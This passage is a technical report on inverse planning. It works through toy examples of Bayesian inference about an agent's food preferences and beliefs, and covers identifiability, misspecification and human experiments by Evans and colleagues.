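Letting the belief vary freely from day to day does not solve the problem. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent starts each day equally likely to give "open" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, regardless of what it saw before. The posterior after the second day is 0.70, still too low. The observer has to connect the belief to what the agent saw. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does this in a restaurant task for language models with a simple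 rule that sets the agent's probability that a restaurant is open to 1 or 0 when the restaurant comes into view. Over several days, the rule also requires the agent to remember what it saw, because an agent that likes noodles but forgets the shop was closed might well try it again a month later.

On the third day the agent hears that the noodle shop has reopened, and believes it. A noodle-lover now takes the long road with probability 0.88 and a cafe-lover with probability 0.12.

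| Day | What the agent knows | Road taken | Likelihood for noodle-lover | Likelihood for cafe-lover | Posterior for noodle-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure whether the shop is open | Long | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Has seen that it is closed | Short | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Has heard that it is open | Long | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 3, alternative | Has heard that it is open | Short | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

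If the agent takes the short road on day three, that choice outweighs the detour on day one. On day one the observer did not know what the agent believed, so the long road was only 4.2 times as probable for a noodle-lover as for a cafe-lover (the 0.50 in the table is an average over the two possible beliefs). On day three the observer does know, so the short road is 7.4 times as probable for a cafe-lover as for a noodle-lover, and the long road would favor a noodle-lover by the same ratio.

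The observer learns nothing about taste from the second day in this table, but could learn something about noise. Suppose the observer had also given a prior probability of 0.1 to the agent picking roads at random. After the first day, the probability of random choice is 0.15, and the probability that the agent prefers noodles is 0.76. On day two the agent takes the short road, as a sensible agent would, so the probability of random choice falls to 0.09 and the probability that it prefers noodles rises to 0.78. If the agent had walked past the closed shop a second time, the probability of random choice would have risen to 0.43.

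### When many episodes reveal little

An episode is evidence about a preference only to the extent that agents with different preferences would act differently in it. Zhang and colleagues designed several tasks around this point. In one, a robot must charge at either a red or a blue station. It prefers one of them but also wants to save energy. In the first four episodes it goes to the red station, which is always closer. Its choice in the fifth shows that it prefers blue.

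The first four trips contribute little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot values its preferred station 1 more than the other, going to red saves it 3 in travel, and alpha is 2. A robot that prefers red then goes there with probability 0.9997, and one that prefers blue goes to red with probability 0.98. Four trips to red raise the probability that the robot prefers red from 0.50 to 0.52. If it then chooses blue when the stations are equally far away, that probability drops to 0.13, although four of its five trips were to red.

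In the paper's opening example, Janice makes tea on two days when the coffee is harder to reach. On the third day both jars are within easy reach, and she makes coffee. Zhang and colleagues conclude that she prefers coffee and had made tea to avoid climbing for the coffee. This is reasonable if her taste is the same every day. If it varies, she may just have wanted a change on the third day, and a careful observer would want to see what she drinks on a few more mornings with both jars within easy reach.

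### Two donut lunches and a detour

In their third example, Evans and colleagues give their model three episodes by the same agent. In the first and third, the agent eats at the donut chain. In the second, it takes Beth's long way round and eats at the vegetarian cafe. Although the agent chose donuts more often, the model's posterior probability that it prefers the cafe is 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval ±0.05). A slim majority of people who saw the same episodes also judged that the agent prefers the cafe.

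An agent with constant utilities can easily produce such a record. From her usual starting point, Beth takes a detour along the eastern route and reaches the cafe. If she started beside the donut shop D2, no detour would let her avoid it, and she would eat donuts. Evans and colleagues note that a Sophisticated planner avoids tempting places when it can and otherwise chooses inconsistently. How often such an agent eats donuts therefore depends on the street layout as well as its tastes.

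The next table shows how one detour can outweigh two donut lunches. The probabilities are invented for this report. The example has only two agent types, with equal priors: a consistent donut-lover, and an agent that prefers the cafe but is prone to temptation.

| Episode | Consistent donut-lover | Tempted cafe-preferrer | Posterior for the cafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Donuts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
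| 2. Detour to the cafe | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 3. Donuts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Each donut lunch favours the donut-lover by a factor of only 1.8, because a tempted cafe-preferrer often eats donuts too. The detour, in which the agent ignores a donut shop four steps away and walks nine steps to a cafe, favours the tempted cafe-preferrer by a factor of 15, because a donut-lover has almost no reason to make it.

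This inference depends on how noisy the donut-lover's choices are. A noisier donut-lover might make the three observed choices with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The posterior for the cafe then ends at 0.37 instead of 0.82, so the same three lunches support the opposite conclusion. If the observer is unsure about the noise, the posterior falls in between, at 0.51 if half of the prior for donut-lovers goes to the noisy version and 0.73 if a tenth does.

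Evans and colleagues report the same effect in their full model. The posterior for the cafe rose above 0.59 as they lowered the prior probability of high noise, although they do not say by how much. Since 0.59 is close to even odds, and reasonable observers could disagree about how noisy people are, the example is only weak evidence that this agent prefers the cafe, but much stronger evidence that counting lunches is a poor way to infer its preference.

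A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts. A cafe-lover who never gives in to temptation would have had to eat donuts by mistake twice, and would also have no reason to take the longer route to the cafe. If the cafe-lover hypothesis gives the three episodes probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, its posterior probability against the consistent donut-lover is 0.20. The donut-lover hypothesis explains two episodes well, and the model treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues also point out that a model that has inferred a noisy agent can make only vague predictions about its future choices.

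A temporary appetite for salad would also explain one cafe lunch among the donut lunches, but it would explain the route less well, because an agent that just wanted the cafe that day would take the direct street. The two extra steps make sense only if the agent had some reason to avoid D2 or to walk past the noodle shop.

StampyAI's copy of the online book follows a similar mistake day by day. Someone has ten days to do a task and leaves it until the last moment. One observer assumes that the person's preferences are consistent over time, and another allows that the person may be a Naive planner who keeps putting the work off. As the days go by, the first observer becomes almost certain that the person doesn't care enough about the task to do it. With two days left, the first observer puts the probability that the person will do the work at the last minute at 0.005, and the second puts it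 at about 0.2. When the person does the work, the first observer must conclude that they cared about it a great deal and that their choices are extremely noisy. The second observer raises the estimate of how much they cared and barely changes the estimate of the noise.

The first observer became so confident because the likelihoods from each day multiply. If someone indifferent to the task were three times as likely to wait on any given day as someone who cared, eight days of waiting would favour indifference by 6,561 to 1. Repetition quickly makes an observer very sure, even if the hypotheses never included the right explanation.

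### Which utility counts as the preference

An obvious objection to the 0.59 figure is that the agent ate donuts twice because it values them, and that attributing those choices to temptation substitutes our judgment for the agent's.

Evans and colleagues use "prefers the cafe" to mean that the cafe has the higher utility before discounting. With Beth's numbers, discounting can reverse the ranking. The cafe is worth 24 and the donuts 10 before discounting, but discounted from beside D2, the cafe is worth 4.80 and the donuts 5.00. Both pairs of numbers describe the same agent type, so calling one or the other her preference doesn't change the predictions about where she eats. By watching more lunches, the observer could learn more about these numbers, but not which pair to call her preference.

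Whether a choice counts as evidence of a preference depends on what the observer means by "preference". The blog post *What are biases, anyway?* distinguishes revealed preferences, which an observer deduces from actions by assuming that the agent is fully rational, from stated preferences and from internal mental judgments. It also quotes the paper *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, which defines preferences as the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and "no lack of self-control". By that definition, a donut lunch that Beth had tried to avoid is not evidence that she prefers donuts to the cafe.

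Behaviour also provides some evidence for the undiscounted utilities. A hyperbolic discounter's choice between two distant meals mostly follows the undiscounted ranking. If Beth had to choose now between donuts whose utility would arrive in 30 steps and a cafe lunch whose utility would arrive in 33, she would value them at 0.32 and 0.71 and choose the cafe. Her undiscounted preference is therefore roughly what she would choose well in advance. Her detour is similar evidence, since she accepts a longer walk to keep her later self out of D2. If an agent ate donuts every day and never tried to avoid them, the observer would have no such reason to distinguish what it chose from what it wanted.

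Further episodes may not show whether Beth's plans reflect her preferences better than her appetite at the door does. Instead of giving in to temptation, she might be a donut-lover who worries too much about her diet when lunch is a long way off. With suitable numbers, both explanations would predict the same walks, so their likelihoods would be equal in every episode. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) discusses the general argument that a person's preferences and biases contain more information than their behaviour does. If that argument is right, the observer has to get the missing information from another source, such as what Beth says about her lunches or an assumption about which of her impulses are errors.

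Such assumptions are easier to make in some cases than in others. The post *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which a single detail changes the price of chocolates. It treats the first as clearly a bias and the third as clearly a difference in preference, but calls the second debatable. Impatience over lunch is probably debatable too. Someone who only wants to predict where Beth will eat doesn't have to settle the question, but someone ordering lunch for her would need to decide which utility to go by before using the 0.59.

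### Choosing the next episode

Some observers can influence what the agent faces next, so they can try to set up the most informative episode instead of waiting for it to occur.

A common method is to calculate how much each possible episode would reduce the observer's uncertainty on average. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. With two possibilities, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the observer is certain. After two days at the noodle shop, the probability that the agent is a noodle-lover is 0.81, so the entropy is 0.71 bits. The observer might consider three options for the third day.

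| Next episode | Possible posteriors for noodle-lover | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is still closed, and the agent knows it | 0.81 either way | 0 bits |
| The agent hears that the shop has reopened | 0.97 or 0.36 | 0.31 bits |
| Someone offers to bring either meal to the agent's desk | Above 0.99, or 0.07 | 0.60 bits |

The last option is the most informative because the agent no longer has to weigh its taste against the walk. Noodles are worth 2 more than the cafe meal to a noodle-lover and 2 less to a cafe-lover, so with alpha = 2 each type chooses its favourite with probability 0.98. The agent also learns from the offer that both meals are available, so the observer does not have to guess what the agent believes.

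*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this kind of rule in small artificial gridworlds, where the observer can choose which demonstrations to request. Choosing them by an information-theoretic criterion lowered the entropy of the posterior and improved the performance of an apprentice trained on them. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and the demonstrations were also synthetic.

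An average can hide a bad outcome, so *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback with the largest information gain in the worst case, since the observer has to choose before seeing the data. The options might be demonstrations from different environments, or from experts who choose in different ways. In the noodle shop example, a worst-case rule that measures information in bits would reject the reopened shop, because the observer's uncertainty would rise from 0.71 bits to 0.94 if the agent then took the short road. Offering either meal at the desk is safer, because uncertainty falls to 0.37 bits or less whichever meal the agent picks.

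The best episode also depends on what the observer wants to know. Bringing both meals to the desk helps the observer learn the agent's tastes, but not whether the agent thought the noodle shop was open on the first day. To tell a consistent donut-lover from someone like Beth, the observer could ask for a binding lunch order a day ahead, then on another day offer the same choice beside the donut shop. Beth would order from the cafe in advance but choose donuts beside the shop, while the donut-lover would choose donuts both times. One such pair would not be conclusive, because noise or a taste for variety could also make the two choices differ. Over several pairs, though, noise and variety should produce switches in both directions, while temptation should mostly produce switches towards donuts.

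## What more observations can and cannot settle

Choosing better episodes helps only if the remaining explanations predict different behaviour in those episodes. Some explanations predict exactly the same behaviour in every episode of a given kind, so observing more episodes of that kind cannot distinguish between them. A trait is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it.

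### Belief multiplied by preference

At the noodle shop, as before, belief and preference affect the choice of road only as a product. Let b be the agent's probability that the shop is open, and g the amount by which it values noodles above the cafe. With alpha = 2 and a detour that costs 1, the log-odds of taking the long road (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

2 × (b × g − 1)

An agent with b = 0.9 and g = 2 takes the long road with probability 0.83, and so does an agent with b = 0.6 and g = 3. Suppose the shop has no fixed schedule, so the agent starts each morning with the same belief regardless of what it found the day before. An observer who starts out thinking the two types equally likely will still think so after watching the agent choose a thousand times.

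The thousand lunches fix the product of b and g at 1.8, and since b cannot exceed 1, g must be at least 1.8. The observer can be sure that the agent prefers noodles, but not by how much. Every pair of values with that product fits the choices equally well, so only the prior can make one pair more probable than another.

Varying the length of the detour does not help with this, although it does reveal the noise. Suppose the log-odds are 1.6 when the detour costs 1 and −0.4 when it costs 2. Their difference gives alpha = 2, and either value then gives the product 1.8 again.

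An episode in which the agent knows that the shop is open does help, because it sets b to 1. The agent with g = 2 then takes the long road with probability 0.88, and the agent with g = 3 with probability 0.98. Because these probabilities are close, an observer who starts from even odds needs about 23 such lunches on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true value if g is 2, and about 41 if g is 3. With a detour that costs 2.5, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and six or seven lunches are enough.

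### What behaviour determines when some things are known

The noodle shop is one example of a general problem: even unlimited observation of an agent's choices gives too little information to determine its preferences and beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust, shows this by counting unknowns. In a town with ten places and two possible actions at each, unlimited observation gives ten numbers, the probability of one of the two actions at each place. The unknowns include twenty utilities (one for each action at each place), the discount factor, and all the agent's beliefs about where its actions lead.

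Suppose the observer already knows the agent's beliefs, discounting and noise. In 2002 Magnac and Thesmar worked out what its choices then reveal about its utilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates their result for softmax choice with exponential discounting (which leaves out hyperbolic discounters such as Alice and Beth). Two sets of utilities produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by an amount of the form

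Φ(this place) − β × average of Φ(next place)

Here Φ is any rule that assigns a number to each place, β is the discount factor per step, and the average is taken over the places where the agent might be next.

For example, one agent may be indifferent to the corner by the noodle shop, while another gains 4.5 from stepping onto it and loses 5 when it steps off again. If β is 0.9, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when the agent decides whether to go there. The gain and loss cancel, so both agents choose every route with the same probability. They would behave differently if a food stall opened on the corner and lunch there ended the walk, because the second agent could then gain the 4.5 without losing the 5. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of walks in the same town, but it can make predictions wrong if the town changes.

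Knowing the utility of one action at each place removes the ambiguity. The observer can calculate the differences in value between actions from the softmax probabilities, use the known action to fix their level, and then work back to all the other utilities. In Kang's example of deciding when to replace a bus engine, replacement is the known action if the researcher fixes the cost of a new engine in advance. The survey also describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serialised fiction. Readers can always stop, and the model sets the utility of stopping to zero.

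Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from innocuous. Both can be right, because any behaviour has some explanation in which the chosen action has the assumed utility, but that explanation may be false. The observer may find this out only when circumstances change, as with the food stall.

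Another remedy is to watch the agent in a second environment. According to the survey, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments determine the utilities up to a constant if actions lead to sufficiently different results in them. A gain and a loss that cancel in one town will generally not cancel in another with different streets. The remaining constant doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

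Several agents with the same preferences can also provide the missing variation. Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a condition on the environments under which an observer can apply what they have learned to a new environment, even if the utilities remain partly undetermined. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that experts who plan over different horizons reveal both their utilities and discount factors.

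None of this distinguishes b = 0.9 and g = 2 from b = 0.6 and g = 3 if the agent is just as unsure about the noodle shop in the second town. The theorems assume that the observer knows what outcomes the agent expects from its actions, and new streets only change the length of the walk.

Economists often fill this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. If the shop is open on 60 per cent of days, the observer sets b to 0.6 and concludes that g is 3. That is correct for an agent who knows how often the shop is open. But an agent who overestimates the probability as 0.9 behaves the same way with g = 2, so the observer would mistake its optimism for a stronger taste for noodles.

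An observer who knows an agent's preferences can instead infer its beliefs. If the observer knows that g is 2, a long-road frequency of 0.83 implies that b is 0.9. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given those utilities, the researchers could use the directions of the serves to infer how players believed each direction affected their chances, though they also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. Sport suits the method because almost everyone accepts that players want to win, whereas a comparable assumption about what people want for lunch is much harder to find.

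An agent's uncertainty can help an observer who knows its beliefs. Whether g is 2 or 3, an agent with almost no noise in its choices takes the long road when it knows the shop is open and the short road when it knows the shop is closed. Now suppose a daily notice gives the chance that the shop is open, and the agent believes it. The agent takes the long road when that chance is above 0.5 if g = 2, or above 0.33 if g = 3. The observer can then tell which g the agent has from its choices on a few days with chances between those values.

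*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for one-off decisions between two options. The preference to be recovered is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake, such as a wasted detour and a missed bowl of noodles. The paper shows that preferences become easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and gives conditions under which this works even if the decision-maker is not optimal. In the noodle example, the advantage depends on low noise. At alpha = 2, the agent's occasional mistakes already reveal something about the strength of its preference, so an uncertain day adds little.

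### Acting on a partial answer

An observer who cannot determine the utilities may still know enough for a particular purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls the set of all utilities consistent with the data the "feasible set". Each new piece of feedback either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. The paper criticizes most existing methods for picking an arbitrary member of the set and treating it as the truth. It recommends instead the choice whose worst possible loss across the set is smallest.

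Suppose the feasible values of g are 2 and 3. Someone choosing which meal to bring to the agent's desk can stop investigating, because noodles are the better choice at either value. Someone deciding whether to send the agent on a detour with a disutility of 2.5, to a shop they know to be open, still needs to investigate. The trip would leave the agent 0.5 worse off if g is 2 and 0.5 better off if g is 3. If the task is to estimate g itself, the safest answer is 2.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5, even though it is not a feasible value. The paper notes that, in general, the safest estimate need not be a possible value.

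Some predictions are also safe without compromise. If roadworks raised the cost of the detour from 1 to 1.5, both agents would take the long road with probability 0.65, because their behaviour would still depend only on the product. Rawat and Rust discuss recent results that identify wider classes of such predictions.

### Telling preferences from irrationality

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examines the case where the observer lacks that knowledge. It models a person as a set of utilities and a "planner", a rule that turns utilities into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. It also assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could add nothing.

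Even then, the person could have any utilities, because for any set of utilities, some planner turns them into the observed behaviour. The proof picks a planner that ignores utilities and always produces that behaviour. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong add that an observer who acts on the person's behalf can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the largest possible loss.

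A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that some absurd pairs are about as short as any that fit the behaviour:

- a planner that ignores utilities, with a person who values nothing;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate utility, with a person who gets 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else;
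- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate utility, with the same numbers made negative.

The argument is that a short program can build each of these from any pair that fits, by running the planner on the utilities to get the behaviour and then wrapping that behaviour in one of the forms above. The absurd pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of the wrapping. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the utilities also takes little code, so the true pair has an opposite of similar length, in which the person is trying, and failing, to avoid everything they really want.

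Softmax choice allows an exact version of this reversal. An agent with alpha = −2 and every utility negated, including the penalty for walking, behaves exactly like the original agent with alpha = 2, because each probability depends only on alpha multiplied by utility. An observer who allowed negative values of alpha could never tell from the agent's choices whether it loved or hated noodles.

How much this damages a simplicity prior depends on what counts as similar length. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The result on reversed pairs limits the difference in length, but it doesn't show which pair is shorter or that the two are equally probable. It does show that the odds between them would come from the choice of programming language, and that no behaviour could correct those odds.

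Mindermann and Armstrong also make a stronger claim, which they argue for but do not prove, that the explanation a reasonable person would accept is much longer than the absurd ones. If it were even twenty bits longer, the prior odds against it would be about a million to one. They argue that a full account of someone's biases must specify how strong each one is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They also take the long failure to find a simple rule for separating preferences from biases as a sign that none exists. The need for detail seems to be the strongest of these points, although the absurd explanations must include some of the same detail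 because they describe the same behaviour.

People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer an agent's preferences.

Inverse planning already relies on several assumptions. Requiring alpha to be zero or more rules out the reversed agent. Evans and colleagues also consider only three ways of planning, which excludes a planner that ignores utilities. Few people would object to either restriction, but they don't settle other cases, such as whether Beth is a cafe-lover prone to temptation or a donut-lover who worries too much about her diet. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data, starting from one that is close to rational.

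Evidence other than choices can help, but it needs assumptions too. Suppose Beth says that she regrets the donuts. Speaking is also behaviour, and whatever her utilities are, some strange enough planner would make her say this. We must therefore assume that people tend to be sincere about their regrets before we can treat her remark as evidence that she prefers the cafe. Most observers would grant that assumption, which is far weaker than perfect rationality. The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, which gives observers a reason to state theirs, but it does not rule out inference from modest ones.

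### Growing confident in the wrong answer

If a model is misspecified, meaning that it contains no agent type matching the real agent, more data may make the observer increasingly certain of something false. This can be worse than using an ambiguous model, which leaves the observer unsure.

Suppose the noodle shop is open, but a noodle-lover wrongly thinks it is closed and takes the short road three days in a row. The agent never passes the shop, so it never discovers its mistake. One observer assumes the agent knows the shop is open. Another thinks the agent's probability for "open" is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and assumes it stays the same each day. Both observers start with even odds that the agent is a noodle-lover or a cafe-lover.

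| Days on the short road | Probability of a cafe-lover, assuming full knowledge | Probability of a cafe-lover, allowing either belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.702 |

The observer who assumes full knowledge multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong preference by 7.4 every day and is soon almost certain of it. The other observer also leans towards the wrong preference, but only to 70 per cent, because an agent who loved noodles but didn't know the shop was open would behave in much the same way. If the agent then heard that the shop was open and took the long road every day, the first observer would need three such days to return to even odds after three days on the short road, and thirty after thirty.

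A standard result in Bayesian statistics describes where such an observer ends up. Suppose the episodes are independent, the agent's behaviour follows fixed probabilities, and the observer considers a limited number of types, none of which rules out anything that actually happens. Each episode adds to the log-odds between two types the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods. Over many episodes, the average addition approaches

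sum over actions of q(action) × log [P(action | type 1) / P(action | type 2)]

where q is how often the real agent takes each action. If this average is positive, the total grows without limit and type 1 wins. The posterior therefore settles on the type, or types, whose predictions are closest to the real frequencies. The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of q(action) divided by the probability that the type gives to the action. The prior affects how long this takes, but not the result, unless it gives the winning type a probability of zero or several types are equally close.

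The closest type can have the wrong preferences. Suppose the noodle-lover is wrongly certain that the shop is closed, and walking past doesn't correct the mistake because the entrance is round the back. This agent takes the short road 88 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a cafe-lover would. An observer who records only which road the agent takes, and assumes the agent has full knowledge, becomes 99 per cent confident that the agent is a cafe-lover after about three lunches.

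The more careful observer eventually makes the same mistake. The closest noodle-lover in their model, with a belief of 0.1, takes the short road 83 per cent of the time. That is close to the real frequency, but not as close as the cafe-lover's 88 per cent, so after about 420 lunches the observer is 99 per cent confident that the person is a cafe-lover. If they also allow for a noodle-lover who is certain that the shop is closed, and divide the noodle-lover's half of the prior equally among the three beliefs, the posterior for a cafe-lover settles at 75 per cent and stays there however many more records of this kind they collect.

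Checking predictions would not expose the error either. As long as the agent thinks the shop is closed, the cafe-lover hypothesis predicts its choice of road perfectly. The prediction fails only when the agent learns that the shop is open.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss these dangers in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In one of their examples, a person walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. In another, a person keeps forgetting their passwords, and an observer might infer that they want to reset them.

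An observer can also be wrong about what the agent is able to do. If the long road to the noodle shop includes a flight of steps and the agent uses a wheelchair, its staying away is not evidence that it dislikes noodles. Deciding what counts as an action also takes judgment. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, and ask whether the blow is evidence of his values. A program that labels actions in video has to assume an answer it cannot check, because video does not show the mental process behind the blow.

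Their main simulation is another version of the procrastination problem, with nine days to do the task. After six days of waiting, the model that assumes consistent preferences again assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task, while the model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. When the person does the task on the last day, the first model's estimate of how much they care jumps back almost to where it was before the nine days of observation.

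Long-term plans make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but slightly wrong details might do worse, and an observer who scored models by how many days they predicted correctly would then choose the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the way someone works usually shows that they are working towards something, but note that models which left out the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models which included it. The observer could also give more weight to the predictions that bear most directly on preferences, such as what happens on day 100.

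Observing more people cannot always replace observing more episodes from each person. Steinhardt and Evans compare the problem with election polls that question a different sample each time. A rise of 2 percentage points for a candidate could mean that 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or that 6 per cent did while 4 per cent switched away. Similarly, if half of a large crowd takes the long road, each person may be choosing at random, or half of them may always go that way. Observing ten trips per person could distinguish these cases, but observing one trip per person could not, however large the crowd. Online services do record individuals' behaviour for years, though they may record someone's reading for a course and miss the exam it was for.

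### Which wrong assumptions do the damage

Every model of human choice is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors an observer can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies these errors for three common models, assuming unlimited data. It examines whether the utilities inferred with each model are still good enough when the data come from an agent that does not fit the model.

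Skalse and Abate use two standards for inferred utilities. The weaker standard requires that the same behaviour be best under the inferred utilities as under the true ones. The stricter standard requires that both sets of utilities rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. Skalse and Abate consider maximum causal entropy as well as perfect optimality and softmax choice. Maximum causal entropy is closely related to softmax, but the agent also values keeping its choices random and plans accordingly.

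| Observer's model | Errors that leave the best behaviour correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal choice | None | None |
| Softmax choice | Any, if the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

These results give observers a reason to assume softmax rather than perfect rationality, even when people do not follow a softmax rule. If someone makes mistakes in a complicated pattern but still takes the best action more often than any other, an observer who assumes softmax will correctly identify that action as the best. This condition is demanding, and Fred, who smokes every day but wants to quit, does not meet it.

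All three models fail both standards if the observer is wrong about where actions lead. They also fail both if the observer is wrong about the discount factor, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The result about where actions lead applies directly to false beliefs. If an agent plans in the false belief that the noodle shop is closed, an observer who assumes it knows the shop is open will be wrong about where the agent expects its actions to lead.

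The test behind these negative results requires the best behaviour, or the ranking, to be exactly right for every possible set of utilities, so even a tiny error counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct map or discount factor to give nearly correct conclusions, but they leave the proof to later work. Limiting the possible utilities can also help. For example, a wrong discount factor may do no harm if only a single step ever brings reward.

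In the noodle shop example, a larger error about the agent's belief leads the observer to misjudge more detours. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent knows the shop is open takes b to be 1, and so mistakes the product of b and g for g. If g is 2 and the agent's belief is 0.9, the observer infers that g is 1.8. This would mislead them about the better road to an open shop only if the detour's disutility were between 1.8 and 2. If the agent's belief is 0.1, they infer that g is 0.2, and would be wrong about any detour with a disutility between 0.2 and 2.

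## Experiments in which people make the inference

Psychologists have tested inverse planning by showing people an agent's path or choice, asking them what the agent wants or believes, and comparing their answers with a model's. Evans and colleagues tested their model this way because they assumed that people are good at judging preferences in simple everyday situations.

### Explaining two walks to lunch

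The first of three experiments by Evans and colleagues had 120 participants in two groups. One group saw Alice's walk, in which she sets out for the cafe and stops for donuts, and the other saw Beth's detour. All participants knew that the agent was well informed about the restaurants, and had watched two earlier episodes suggesting that the agent liked the cafe best. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. These were the explanations people gave most often in a pilot study that asked them to explain the same walks in their own words.

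People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. The alternatives included wanting a change from the cafe and liking donuts or a long walk. Because the earlier episodes had already indicated a preference for the cafe, the experiment tested how people explain a departure from a known preference, not how they discover the preference.

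In Experiment 2 participants saw no earlier episodes, and nobody told them that the agent was well informed. The two donut shops could now differ in quality in Alice's walk, and the noodle shop was closed in Beth's. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. One wrote that the agent had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. Another thought the agent might like the second donut shop better than the first.

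Evans and colleagues grouped the explanations by the property of the agent each mentioned. False beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation, and the three highest-scoring properties for each walk were the same for people and the model. Only the rankings are comparable, because people's scores measure how often they gave an explanation and the model's scores measure how well a property fits the walk. With 40 participants, a share of 30 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so small differences between explanations could easily be due to chance.

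Temptation was the highest-rated explanation in Experiment 1 but was not the leading explanation in Experiment 2. A Bayesian observer would shift in the same direction, because participants in Experiment 2 lacked the evidence that ruled out the other explanations. But they also wrote explanations instead of rating them, so the missing evidence may not account for the whole change.

### Twenty-seven people out of fifty

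In Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues showed fifty people the three episodes described earlier, in which the agent eats donuts, takes the long way round to the cafe, and eats donuts again. They then asked directly whether the agent prefers the cafe or the donut shop. They report that 54 per cent chose the cafe, "+/- 7 for 95% CI", and compare this with their model's posterior of 59 per cent.

The interval appears to be wrong. If 27 of 50 people give an answer, the standard error of the share is

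√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.07

A 95 per cent interval is about twice as wide, at 14 points either side, and runs from 40 to 68 per cent. That range includes an even split, so the experiment doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the cafe. If all 50 participants had chosen by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have chosen the cafe about one time in three. Narrowing the interval to 7 points either side would have required about 195 people, and excluding an even split with a result of 54 per cent would have required about 600.

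This result is some evidence that people don't simply count choices. If everyone took the most frequent choice to be the favourite, nearly all the answers would have been donuts. But guessing would also produce about half, and a comparison group could help to distinguish guessing from inference. This group would see the same three lunches, except that the agent would take the direct street to the cafe. If people infer temptation from the detour, fewer people in this group should name the cafe as the favourite.

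The closeness of 54 and 59 per cent is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the first is the share of participants who said the cafe and the second is the probability the model gave it. If every participant had reasoned exactly like the model, reached 0.59 and named the more likely restaurant, all 50 would have said the cafe. The share would be near 59 per cent only if people chose each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it. A group in which 27 people were certain of the cafe and 23 were certain of donuts would also produce 54 per cent, although nobody in it agreed with the model. Asking each person for a probability would have avoided the problem.

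### The food trucks

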